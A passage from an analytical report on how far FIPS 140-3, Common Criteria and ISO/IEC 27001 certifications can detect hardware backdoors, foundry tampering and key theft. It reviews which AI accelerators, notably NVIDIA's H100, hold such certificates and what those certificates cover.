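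At EAL4 and EAL5, the developer must make all of this material available for the product's security functions, but the evaluator formally checks only a sample. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must link all of it to the design description. Even so, ISO/IEC considers examining everything impractical in almost all cases, and thinks it would probably add no assurance beyond a well-chosen sample. This is sensible for honest mistakes, because an experienced evaluator knows which parts are difficult to get right, but it is less convincing for a deliberate change. If an evaluator reads a tenth of the code and a backdoor is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the evaluator has only a one in ten chance of even seeing the relevant lines.

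None of these materials is the finished chip. ISO/IEC mentions, in its introduction to ADV_IMP, that developers make "the implementation itself" available at higher levels, but neither of the two requirements that follow includes it. A foundry could alter the chip after the evaluator has approved a sound layout.

An optional group of requirements, ALC_TDA, addresses part of this gap. The developer makes a timestamped record of the design files its tools used to generate the product and protects that record against changes. The strictest version requires the developer to generate a second copy from the same files and explain any difference in how the two work. This helps show that the evaluator read the real files. It would not expose a corrupted tool that makes the same change each time, and the record does not cover what the foundry later did with the files. No EAL includes ALC_TDA, so a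 buyer would have to ask for it separately.

Development-site security covers the people and buildings involved in development, and the protection of design files while the developer and its partners work on them and move them between sites. Delivery begins when the finished product leaves for the customer, and the requirement for secure delivery procedures is the same at EAL2 as at EAL7. A vendor can therefore raise its product from EAL2 to EAL7 without having to improve its protection against someone who opens a shipment.

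### Rating an attack

Common Criteria includes vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluator looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. FIPS 140-3 has no equivalent. At EAL1, the evaluator starts from publicly known weaknesses. At higher levels, the evaluator also uses the design documents and must show that the product resists attackers of a given attack potential. Attack potential is a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

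The most developed scoring system covers smartcards and similar devices, such as the chips in passports and bank cards. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out points for two phases of an attack. In identification, an attacker works out the attack and writes instructions for it. In exploitation, someone else follows those instructions on another device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases and uses different point values.

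Thiebeauld (2015), in *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?*, works through an example in which an attacker extracts an AES encryption key from a secure chip by a statistical side-channel attack, for instance on measurements of its power use. ENISA's 2025 tables give the same points as Thiebeauld's slides.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
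| Time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Skill | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples needed | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **9** |

The attack scores 26 points. Scores from 25 to 30 mean that the chip resists attackers of moderate potential, which is enough for the vulnerability analysis at EAL5. EAL6 and EAL7 require resistance to attackers of high potential, which starts at 31 points, so the chip would fail at those levels.

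Small changes in circumstances greatly change the result. The largest item in the score is the six points for critical knowledge, which is information the developer restricts to a few teams. If that information leaked, the attack would score 20 and the chip would resist only basic attackers. If every chip contained the same key, ENISA's rules would allow no points for exploitation, because one successful attack would expose them all. The score would then be 17, which also means resistance only to basic attackers.

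Suppose instead that the developer improves its defences, so that identifying the attack takes more than a month and repeating it on each further chip takes between a week and a month. The score rises to exactly 31 and the chip passes, although the attacker can still extract the key. Passing at the highest grade means the easiest attack the laboratory found was hard to carry out, but there may be easier ones it did not find.

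The scale also stops well below the most capable attackers. ENISA classes equipment costing more than €200,000 as "bespoke", and expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the strictest level. The draft SL5 standard for AI laboratories assumes an attacker with far greater resources. An insider at the chip's maker may already have the critical knowledge that the tables rate as hard to obtain.

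Scores can also fall over time, because the effort of inventing a new attack technique earns points only until a date that the certification authorities set. The same chip could therefore pass one year and fail a few years later. Thiebeauld warns that a certificate is valid only at its date of issue, which matters for accelerators that stay in service for several years.

These tables were not designed for GPUs. They give an attack no points for needing up to nine samples, which is reasonable for smartcards but odd for data-centre accelerators that cost thousands of times as much. Thiebeauld, who ran a security company when he gave the example, also observed that no active expert committee maintained ratings for products other than secure chips and terminals.

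### Smartcard chips in Europe and protection profiles in the United States

European evaluations of smartcard chips show how rigorous Common Criteria testing can be. ENISA's catalogue of attacks includes cutting and adding wires inside the chip, disabling its sensors, disturbing it with lasers or voltage changes, and measuring its power use and electromagnetic emissions. The laboratory must consider all of these attacks and agree with the certification body on which to carry out. It may also receive samples with some countermeasures switched off, to help it find weak points faster before returning to the real product. The developer can challenge the resulting score, and the certification body decides if the developer and laboratory cannot agree.

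These evaluations extend to the factories. Where a score depends on the developer keeping sensitive information secret, ENISA requires a site audit to confirm that the information is well protected. It counts every organisation involved in developing and producing the chip as part of the developer, including a subcontractor that makes the masks, the plates that carry the layout pattern into manufacturing. Such audits may well reduce the chance that someone inserts a Trojan, but they hardly change the chance of detecting one that is already there, because they do not reveal an altered transistor. In the formula for certified products that still have a problem, an audit lowers *p*, while testing raises *d*.

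Smartcard chips suit in-depth evaluation because they are small and closed. Thiebeauld argues that their makers can control development and manufacture, and that a laboratory can examine the whole chip in depth. He thought full coverage was impossible for mobile devices because they have many interfaces and suppliers. A data-centre GPU is closer to a mobile device in this respect, because it has separate memory stacks and its firmware arrives with the driver.

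The US scheme instead evaluates products against protection profiles that prescribe the tests, and the result is conformance to the profile rather than an EAL. The profiles require exact conformance. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), which companies, laboratories and government schemes wrote together, explains that this means the security target must include every mandatory requirement in the profile and may not add any from outside it.

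Exact conformance makes certificates easier to compare and prevents a vendor from dropping an inconvenient requirement. It also prevents a vendor from adding a deeper examination to the same certificate. If a profile leaves out a threat, every product certified against that profile has the same gap.

For example, *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), published by the National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the US scheme, prescribes a test for debug ports. Engineers use these connections to test a device, and attackers use them to read its memory. The vendor must disclose every debug port to the evaluator, who checks the list against public documents and the findings of reverse engineers. The evaluator then connects probes, invents a credential, and runs every documented command to see whether any of them reveals or alters protected data. This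 test has a good chance of finding a port that the maker forgot to lock, but it would probably miss a secret command on that port because the evaluator runs only documented ones.

### Recognition across borders and the EU scheme

Under the 2014 version of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, member countries accept each other's certificates for products evaluated against collaborative protection profiles, which several national schemes have approved. For other certificates, they recognise the assurance requirements only up to EAL2, plus procedures for fixing flaws. Evaluators first examine development-site security at EAL3 and source code at EAL4, so recognition limited to EAL2 leaves out much of the work that examines a chip's internals. European countries agreed among themselves to recognise higher levels, particularly for smartcards and similar devices.

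The EU has since created its own scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC, whose certificates are valid in every member state. The European Commission adopted the regulation in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. The scheme's technical rules are still developing. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), ENISA's page for the scoring tables, dates the version now in force 16 December 2025.

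EUCC certificates have two levels, "substantial" and "high". The name "high" can mislead because the level only requires a vulnerability analysis at least as strict as the one in EAL4, which assumes an attacker of enhanced-basic potential, two grades below "high" potential in the scoring tables. A buyer who wants the strictest attack testing should therefore look for AVA_VAN.5 in the certificate.

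### The nearest profiles to an AI accelerator

The two recent profiles that come closest to AI accelerators were written for broader classes of product. The profile for general-purpose computing platforms covers servers, laptops and similar machines, and lists GPUs among their usual components. It is meant for machines that can host operating systems or several applications, so it fits an AI server better than a GPU card on its own. The profile for dedicated security components covers isolated hardware and firmware that store keys and perform security functions inside a larger device. The security processors on an H100 broadly match this description, since they have an identity fixed in the hardware and can produce attestation reports. The two profiles can also be used together, because a server evaluation may leave out a security component that has its own evaluation.

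Both profiles address relevant threats. The server profile lists malicious firmware updates, attackers who try to stay hidden in the firmware, and customers who use side channels to learn about other customers. The component profile includes physical probing and deliberately induced faults. But the component profile's assurance requirements are essentially those of EAL1. The developer supplies a basic description of the interfaces, and the standard set has no requirements for a design description, source code, site security or delivery. A supporting document prescribes tests for each function, so the examination is probably more demanding than EAL1 suggests, but an evaluator still has little chance of finding something hidden in the circuits.

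The server profile deals with the four deliberate threats mainly by assuming them away:

- It assumes that the people who develop and build the product are not hostile, which rules out a maker's backdoor.
- It assumes that the hardware components are uncompromised when the machine is built, which rules out a Trojan from a foundry or supplier.
- It assumes that the machine stays intact until it reaches the customer's site, which rules out tampering in transit.
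- It assumes that the manufacturer's root signing credential is secure, which rules out the theft of the most important key.

It also assumes that roots of trust contain nothing malicious "as their integrity cannot be verified". There is a reasonable argument for this assumption. A product cannot defend itself against the people who made it, so a profile of its defences has to assume an honest maker. A buyer worried about the maker or its suppliers would need evidence from another source.

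The profile explains less well who makes these assumptions true. Under Common Criteria, each assumption should rest on an objective for the product's surroundings. The profile does call for manufacturers to prevent compromise between manufacture and delivery. But it bases the assumptions about honest developers, sound components and a secure signing credential on the objective that the customer's administrator is careful and trustworthy. A data-centre administrator has no influence over any of these.

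The component profile similarly assumes that the maker has put no intentionally malicious capabilities in the root of trust. It states that it has no requirements against threats covered by its assumptions.

The server profile treats physical access differently for two kinds of data centre. The basic case adds no physical protection because the building is supposed to provide it. The enhanced case adds protection for sites where the buyer cannot rely on the building or wants more. Both cases assume a trustworthy administrator. The component profile assumes that attackers never have prolonged, unsupervised access and that the device's owner is not an attacker.

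These assumptions suit a company that runs its own servers but conflict with confidential computing, where the operator is the possible attacker. A cloud operator owns and administers the machine and can spend as long with it as an attack requires. A product could satisfy both profiles without any evidence that it resists attacks by that operator.

A European protection profile comes closer to what such a customer would want. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified it in 2022, and it applies the smartcard approach to secure subsystems built into larger chips. A GPU maker could use it for the processor that holds the device's identity key. The arithmetic units, memory stacks and circuit board would remain outside the target of evaluation.

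## What ISO/IEC 27001 audits

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines an organisation's information security management system (ISMS), the policies and processes by which it manages security risks, whereas FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria laboratories examine products. The organisation declares the scope of its ISMS, which might be the whole company, one factory or a single online service, and the certificate applies only within that scope. A chip company can therefore hold a valid certificate that does not cover the teams who design its chips.

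ISO/IEC 27001's requirements are meant to suit organisations of every type and size, so they set hardly any fixed level of security. They are meant for judging whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements".

### From risks to controls

Some requirements are compulsory for every organisation. Senior managers must support the system, staff must be competent for their work, and the organisation must audit itself, review the results and correct any problems it finds.

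The organisation must also carry out a risk assessment. It first decides which risks it will accept. It then identifies what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope, estimates how likely and serious each event would be, and names an owner for each risk. Integrity is particularly important for chips, because someone can sabotage a design file without stealing it.

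The next step is risk treatment. An organisation can stop the risky activity, reduce the risk, share it with an insurer or retain it "by informed choice", a phrase from ISO's rules for certifiers (ISO, 2024). To reduce a risk, it selects controls, which are measures such as locks, access rules and code reviews. It must compare its selection with the 93 reference controls in Annex A of the standard, of which 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological.

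The organisation records the outcome in a statement of applicability, where it lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why, states whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any of the 93. Organisations use the list of 93 to check for gaps and do not have to implement everything on it, according to ISO27001security, a reference site on these standards.

Suppose a GPU maker judges that a foundry employee is unlikely to alter its chip layout and that inspecting finished chips would be expensive, so it accepts the risk. An auditor could object if the company had ignored its own criteria for accepting risks or had no basis for its estimate, but could not order it to inspect chips. A competitor that examined samples from every batch under a microscope would receive the same certificate.

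### The audit and the three-year cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decides whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, visits sites and checks records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation has to correct any serious failure before the certification company issues a certificate.

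An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full recertification audit before it expires. The yearly audits give it an advantage over a certificate for a single product version. IBM's cloud infrastructure business, for example, has been certified since October 2014. Bureau Veritas (2026) recertified it in August 2026, and the new certificate runs until October 2029.

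Auditors work from samples. Suppose a company is late in removing access for one departing employee in 20, and the auditor checks ten departures. The auditor then has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one late removal. EY CertifyPoint (2024) cites the limits of sampling in a disclaimer on a certificate for ISO/IEC 27017, a related cloud standard, and states that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

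### The controls closest to chip-making

Annex A does not mention chip design or manufacturing, but several of its controls apply to them. The table shows the evidence an auditor would typically ask for and the decisions left to the company.

| Control | What an auditor would look at | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier security (5.19, 5.20, 5.22) | List of suppliers, security terms in contracts, records of reviews | Which terms to demand, and whether to inspect suppliers or accept their certificates |
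| ICT supply chain (5.21) | Procedure for buying hardware and software, and signs that staff follow it | Which components are critical, and whether to test them for tampering |
| Access to source code (8.4) | Who can read or change code, and whether their current jobs require it | Whether circuit descriptions and layout files count as source code |
| Secure development (8.25) | Written rules, and review and test records from a few projects | What the rules demand, and how deep the reviews go |
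| Change management (8.32) | Requests, approvals and test results for a sample of changes | Who may approve a change, and whether chip revisions follow the same procedure as IT changes |
| Physical security (7.1 to 7.4) | Doors, visitor logs and cameras, usually during a site visit | Which areas need protection, and who may enter them |

The supply-chain control looks the most promising for a GPU buyer. In the guidance that accompanies the list, ISO/IEC recommends tracing critical components to their origin and using tamper-evident labels, hashes or digital signatures to check that parts are genuine. It also recommends getting assurance that products work "without any unexpected or unwanted features", which would rule out backdoors and hardware Trojans.

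However, this is only advice. The control requires the company to have a process for managing supply-chain risks, and that process can be a questionnaire that suppliers fill in once a year. The guidance also says that customers generally cannot inspect a vendor's quality control, and suggests relying on the vendor's reputation instead. It mentions Common Criteria as another source of assurance, but the US profile for servers assumes that the hardware components are uncompromised. A company could therefore follow both documents without anyone checking for hardware Trojans.

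### A chip designer's certificate, narrow and wide

A company might design AI accelerators, have a foundry make them, and rent some of them out through its own cloud service. It might certify the cloud service and its corporate IT, meaning email, laptops and staff accounts, because cloud customers ask for the certificate and these departments already keep the sort of records that auditors want.

Every step from design to shipping is then outside the scope. The auditor does not look at how the company chooses ready-made circuit blocks, who can edit the HDL code, how engineers turn it into a layout, or where the firmware signing key is kept. The audit also excludes mask-making, wafer production, packaging, the writing of secret keys into fuses, board assembly and delivery. Corporate IT security still protects the chips a little, because it makes it harder to steal an engineer's email password,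 which an attacker might do first to get the design files.

Now suppose the company extends the scope to its design environment, including the HDL archive, the design tools, the servers that store finished layouts and the system that signs firmware. The largest improvement is probably in protection against theft of the signing key, which a sensible risk assessment would rank near the top. The company might keep the key in a device that never releases it, require two people to approve each signature, and log every use. The auditor can compare the list of people with signing rights against personnel records, then pick several signatures from the log and ask for the matching release approvals. Neither FIPS 140-3 testing nor the US server profile examines this key, so a well-scoped ISO/IEC 27001 certificate adds assurance that they don't provide.

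A dishonest insider would also find it harder to tamper with a design. To add a hidden circuit, an engineer would need access to the right files and a colleague's approval, and would leave a record that investigators could use later. But the colleague might miss a well-disguised change, and the auditor, who reads approval records rather than circuits, would see only that someone had approved it.

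The wider scope still includes no test of the chip. If a foundry employee altered the layout after receiving it, the designer's records would still be in order and the designer would pass the audit. As with Common Criteria site audits, good management can make such changes rarer, but the audit cannot detect one. The certificate also gives little protection against a backdoor that the company's own managers want, because they decide which risks are acceptable and the access controls would help them keep the backdoor secret.

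### What chip makers and clouds have certified

Intel, which makes AI accelerators as well as processors, has published several certificates with quite different scopes. The certification company SGS issued one for Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service for customers. SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025) was valid until September 2026. It resembles the narrow example above because it covers the attestation service and not chip production.

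Two other certificates concern Intel's foundry business. Intel's *Certificate US24/00000503* (2024) covers its customer relations system, its customer portal and the "silicon design collaboration chambers" where it works with customers on designs. SGS's *Certificate US25/00000487* (2025) covers the protection of information related to silicon manufacturing and advanced packaging, but it doesn't cover whole factories. Apart from the headquarters, it lists one site in New Mexico and one in Arizona, and at each it covers only the people, processes and premises "supporting" particular software applications. A salesperson could truthfully call Intel's foundry "ISO 27001 certified" based on either certificate.

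TSMC's scope is more useful to a buyer worried about Trojans. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, it covers the protection of customers' design and manufacturing information, including "IP merge, mask data preparation, mask making, warehousing" and supporting IT for 300 mm wafer production in Tainan. In IP merge, the foundry inserts complete circuit blocks into a customer's layout, and this is one of the steps where a dishonest employee could swap in altered cells. TSMC has held the certificate since 2008, and the current one is valid until April 2029. The scope, as TSMC words it, does not cover wafers from its Arizona factory. TSMC also has Common Criteria site certifications, which cover more of production, testing and shipment.

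Smaller companies limit the scope of their certificates in similar ways. Design & Reuse's *ADTechnology Obtains ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certification* (2026) reports that the South Korean design house ADTechnology certified the IT operations and infrastructure that support its chip design services, a scope close to the wider one in the example. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the foundry GlobalFoundries covers processes that handle customer information and intellectual property in a few named systems.

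The two largest designers of data-centre GPUs disclose less. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* page lists ISO 27001 among its "compliance offerings" but gives no certificate number, site or scope. The page also lists two related standards for cloud services, so the certificate may well cover NVIDIA's cloud business and not its chip design, but an outsider cannot tell. AMD says only that "we strive to align our security controls" to ISO 27001 and other frameworks. A company can align with a standard without an outside audit, and AMD does not appear to have published a certificate.

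Cloud operators usually certify the places where accelerators run. *Certificate TW07/00009*, held by Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing, covers the "operation, maintenance and management" of its data centres and networks, and its supercomputing and cloud services. For a customer, this is relevant to threats such as a technician tampering with a server or an administrator copying a model, but it provides no evidence about the condition of the GPUs when they arrived.

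Many of these certificates also cite a statement of applicability by version or date, but companies seldom publish it. A buyer who wants to know whether a foundry excluded the controls on source code, for example, has to ask for the statement, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

Ideally, researchers would certify some companies at random and compare breaches between the certified and uncertified groups. Nobody appears to have done this, and simply comparing companies that chose certification with those that didn't is misleading. Some companies seek certification because they have just suffered a breach or attract many attackers, which makes certification look harmful. Others already have good security and find certification easy, which makes it look more effective than it is.

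The most careful relevant study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, examines security measures rather than certificates. It analyses a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021, using the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive issued in 2017. About 46 per cent of these firms had handled a cyberattack, successful or not, in the previous 12 months. At first, firms with more security measures seemed to have more incidents, probably because many had added the measures after an attack.

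To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the firms' answers on whether they had fully implemented the directive. It came out well before the period studied, so firms that implemented it were more likely to have had their defences in place before that period began. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adopting more measures led to fewer incidents. For large firms that used cloud services and sold online, adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

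The direction of this result is believable, but its size is less certain. Firms that had fully implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of the 20 measures in the survey, against 14.7 for the rest, and 42 per cent of them had incidents, against 49 per cent of the rest. The analysis adjusts for size, industry and similar factors, then attributes the gap to the measures. But the researchers interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and a vigilant firm probably does other useful things that the survey did not count, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the measures. The study supports ISO/IEC 27001 only to the extent that certification leads companies to adopt measures they would otherwise have skipped. It counts attacks on companies' own systems but not tampering with the products they sell.

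A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators examined the effect of certification on technical security, but did not measure breaches. According to a summary by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the effect was significant and positive for small operators, unclear for medium-sized ones and negative for large ones. Perhaps small operators had more to learn from the process, while large ones put effort into paperwork instead of their networks. Most chip makers are large, so the finding is not encouraging for them, but they differ from grid operators in many ways.

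Other evidence is weaker. *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* was published by PECB, which sells certification, and its claim would mean little even if it were correct. By PECB's count, only about 24,000 companies held certificates in 2014. If one in 100 potential victims had a certificate and certification did not affect the risk of a breach, a list of 20 large breaches would have an 82 per cent chance of including no certified company. Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most relevant areas for prevention. Because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, the comparison cannot show how often certified organisations avoid one.

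Several researchers have studied share prices instead, with conflicting results. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that prices rose after 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification, but *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that they fell. Either way, investors may have been reacting to the cost of certification or the new customers it might bring.

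## Which AI accelerators hold certificates, and for which parts

NVIDIA's H100 is the clearest example of an AI accelerator with its own security certificate. It holds FIPS 140-3 certificate 5446, at Level 2, which the CMVP probably issued in late July 2026, more than three and a half years after the chip went on sale. NIST's lists of pending modules include no accelerator from AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel or Huawei under its own name. These companies have mostly certified other products, such as server processors, network cards and small security chips.

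### What Level 2 establishes about the H100

Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA, announced that the validation confirms "the product meets rigorous government security requirements". The announcement gives the certificate's number and level, but not the cryptographic boundary, the hardware and firmware versions or the approved services. Corsec refers readers to the module's security policy on NIST's site for those details. The announcement also mentions confidential computing, NVLink and a feature that divides one GPU among several users. These come from a general description of the H100, but a buyer could easily mistake them for features the laboratory tested.

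A module's overall level is the lowest it received in any area, so the H100, with an overall level of 2, must meet at least the Level 2 requirements in every area that applies to it, including those for tamper evidence and delivery.

The H100 may have more physical protection than Level 2 requires, because a module can exceed its overall level in one area. For example, an Apple security module in NIST's review queue is labelled "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The H100's security policy should give its level in each area and show whether NVIDIA claimed any side-channel defences.

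### Where the boundary could run

Whether the certificate covers the parts that do the AI work depends on where NVIDIA drew the boundary. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Security processors on the die | Stored keys and cryptographic circuits | Compute cores, memory stacks, NVLink, circuit board |
| The GPU package | Also the compute cores, memory stacks and NVLink circuits | Circuit board and the wiring to other GPUs |
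| The whole board | Also the board's other components | The server, its main processor and the other GPUs |

The module's name is weak evidence for one of the wider boundaries. NVIDIA submitted it as "H100 Tensor Core GPU", while Micron, KIOXIA and Samsung put "sub chip" in the names of modules that occupy only part of a chip. But the name of AMD's Genoa module is much broader than its contents justify, so a buyer should not rely on the name.

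Even a wide boundary might add little assurance about the compute cores. The laboratory receives source code or circuit descriptions for components inside the boundary, which for a whole H100 would mean the design of 80 billion transistors. ISO/IEC 19790 lets a vendor exclude components from the requirements if they cannot interfere with the module's secure operation. NVIDIA would have had a strong reason to exclude the compute cores, since their purpose isn't cryptography. The cores could then sit inside a tamper-evident package even though the laboratory never looked at their design.

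The firmware inside the boundary may also be only part of what the GPU runs. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a start-up process in which the driver gives the Foundation Security Processor the signatures for a piece of firmware and its location in the server's memory. The processor checks and starts that firmware, which then loads the software for the GPU System Processor. If the boundary enclosed only the Foundation Security Processor and its own code, the certificate would cover the first check but not the programs that run afterwards.

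For confidential computing, the most relevant services in the security policy are encrypting data that crosses the PCIe link and signing attestation reports. If both are approved services, the certificate is evidence that the H100 performs their cryptography correctly. If the module only checks firmware signatures at startup, the certificate provides no evidence about either.

### The H100's path to a certificate

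The H100 reached the market in late 2022, and NVIDIA added software support for its confidential computing in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. The module joined NIST's list of modules under test on 22 February 2024. It was still on the list in August and October 2025, according to copies saved by sec-certs (*FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, 2025).

Modules are supposed to leave this list when the laboratory sends its report to the CMVP. If NIST followed that rule for the H100, NVIDIA and the laboratory spent almost 20 months on testing and documents, and the government's part took less than 10. This split is uncertain because NIST may not always move entries promptly. In November 2026, Micron had a module with the same name on both the under-test list and the review list, which could mean that NIST had not yet removed the older entry or that Micron had submitted two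 versions.

Corsec's announcement is undated, but the certificate's number indicates roughly when the CMVP issued it. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT’s post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3* reports that Thales TCT announced its validation on 29 July, and ExecutiveBiz gives that certificate's number as 5450. However, the numbers are not always in date order, as a certificate sheet from NIST (2026) dates number 5165 two weeks later than number 5169. The H100's certificate therefore most likely dates from late July, but early August is possible.

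Thales TCT makes hardware security modules, devices that protect cryptographic keys. Certification is part of launching a product for a company like this, and its validated version was not due for release until August. NVIDIA, by contrast, sold the H100 for years without a certificate, so early customers had to decide whether to trust the GPU's cryptography before validation was complete.

NVIDIA had also moved on to its next generation of GPUs, Blackwell. Driver notes in NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* list the Blackwell-based B200, B300 and GB200 alongside the H100. In late November 2026, neither of NIST's two lists of pending modules showed an NVIDIA GPU. A buyer who insists on a certified GPU may therefore have to choose the H100 over Blackwell, even though Blackwell encrypts data moving between GPUs over NVLink and the H100 does not.

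Firmware updates can also take an H100 out of its certified configuration, because a FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to particular versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that customers who use the confidential-computing features with firmware 1.8.0 or later for its multi-GPU Hopper systems cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Blocking old firmware is sensible, since an attacker might otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. But if the certificate names only older firmware, a customer who has updated cannot return to the certified configuration. Before updating, the customer would need to compare the version numbers in the security policy with those on the machine.

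### NVIDIA's Vera PSC module

NVIDIA has since submitted a module called Vera PSC. Vera is an Arm-based server processor that works alongside NVIDIA's GPUs, not an accelerator. Mitchell (2026, *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres*) reported on 1 September that deliveries had begun. In its networking documentation, NVIDIA expands PSC as Platform Security Controller, an embedded security engine. The name suggests that the module's boundary covers all or part of this controller but not Vera's general-purpose cores.

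The module reached the CMVP far sooner in the product's life than the H100 did. It was already at the fee stage on 21 August 2026, shortly before the reported deliveries. A security controller is much smaller than a GPU, so NVIDIA may have found it easier to document and test, although the H100's cryptographic boundary might be just as small.

The module's current status is unclear. On 6 November, sec-certs still listed it as under review, but it did not appear in the queue that NIST published on 23 November. The CMVP may have issued a certificate, NVIDIA may have withdrawn the module, or it may be one of nine modules that NIST included in its total of 183 but did not list.

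A certificate by that date would have been fairly quick, because the CMVP normally still has to resolve comments with the laboratory after its first review. According to sec-certs, this took 23 days for an encryption engine on Amazon's Nitro card, from 13 May to 5 June 2026. Vera PSC would have had to complete the same steps and leave the queue within 17 days.

Even if NVIDIA has the certificate, it would not automatically cover a GPU with a similar controller. AMD has obtained separate certificates for its security coprocessor in different processor families, because each is a different module with its own hardware version. NVIDIA could probably reuse some documents and test results, but a buyer of its GPUs would still need a certificate that covers the GPU's version of the controller.

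### The DRIVE OS certificate

NVIDIA also holds a Common Criteria certificate, but it covers software for vehicles. DRIVE OS, the company's operating software for car computers, has a virtualization layer that divides one computer among several virtual machines. This could, for example, keep a fault in the entertainment system from affecting software that helps drive the car.

sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* shows that the Dutch scheme certified the product at EAL4 on 19 February 2026, after an evaluation by the laboratory SGS Brightsight. The certificate runs until February 2031. NVIDIA added one requirement to the standard EAL4 set, ALC_FLR.1, which calls for procedures to track and correct reported security flaws. The plus sign in "EAL4+" therefore does not mean that the laboratory carried out a tougher attack test.

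The examination was still fairly thorough, since at EAL4 evaluators see source code and test the product against attackers of enhanced-basic potential. It gives reasonable assurance that the software keeps virtual machines apart as NVIDIA claims, at least against attackers with modest resources.

NVIDIA wrote the security target without claiming conformance to a protection profile, so it chose the threats and functional requirements itself. Most of the requirements that sec-certs found in the document concern access control, such as which virtual machine may read, write or execute something. Others cover identifying the parties that request access, raising an alarm after a violation and failing safely. The list includes no requirements for cryptographic functions or resistance to physical tampering. sec-certs compiles the list by automatically searching for requirement codes, so it could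 miss an entry, but the emphasis on access control is clear.

The security target also excludes attacks inside a virtual machine, so if an attacker gets a virtual machine to run malicious instructions, the certificate does not cover protection of that machine's contents. This exclusion is reasonable for software that keeps virtual machines apart, because it cannot ensure that every program a customer installs is sound. But customers who run AI models also need protection for the model and data inside their own virtual machine.

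The certificate provides almost no evidence about the security of a data-centre GPU. The laboratory examined one version of a software layer and took everything else as given. That layer does not include the H100's secure boot, attestation, memory isolation or NVLink connections. The setting also differs, because a cloud customer may want protection from the company that owns the machine. The certificate does show that NVIDIA can take a product through an EAL4 evaluation, and NVIDIA could use that experience if it submitted the firmware of a GPU's security processor.

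### Accelerators from other makers

AMD's Instinct GPUs compete directly with NVIDIA's. AMD's web page for government and regulated customers presents its FIPS 140-3 portfolio, including EPYC server processors, Ryzen and Threadripper processors, and Pensando networking processors, but does not mention Instinct. The page may not be complete, but AMD would have good reason to advertise a certified accelerator there, so the omission is fairly good evidence that Instinct had no FIPS 140-3 certificate when the page was written.

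AMD continues to certify other chips. A later version of atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists certificates 5583 and 5584, both at Level 1 and dated 13 November 2026, for the security coprocessor in the Ryzen PC processors code-named "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2". The AMD product in the queue that comes closest to an accelerator is Versal, a family of programmable chips, some of which contain circuits for AI. NIST has listed a Versal module as under test since August 2025, without specifying which chips it covers.

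Google has many modules in the system, but none that names its TPU. On 18 March 2026, the CMVP certified two of them, Titan-BPN and River Redux. Titan is Google's name for its family of security chips, but neither module name identifies the machines that contain the module. Google also has several encryption engines under test or review, and Intel has submitted engines with the same names. The engines appear to belong to a networking and storage chip that the two companies developed together.

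A Google product has also passed much more demanding tests under Common Criteria. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* includes its certificate at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the strictest vulnerability analysis, under a protection profile for small, smartcard-type security chips. Google therefore has experience with this kind of evaluation, but a result under that profile does not apply to a TPU.

Two of Amazon's modules on the November under-test list are for its Nitro cards, one for networking and one for storage encryption. Nitro cards handle these tasks in Amazon's servers, including those with its Trainium accelerators. Most of Microsoft's entries are for software such as Windows and Azure Linux, and none names its Maia chip. Intel has submitted modules for several PC processors but none for its Gaudi accelerator. Huawei has no displayed entries, for Ascend or any other product. Chinese companies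 can use the programme, as Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision do, but Huawei has little reason to pay for a certificate aimed mainly at North American government buyers.

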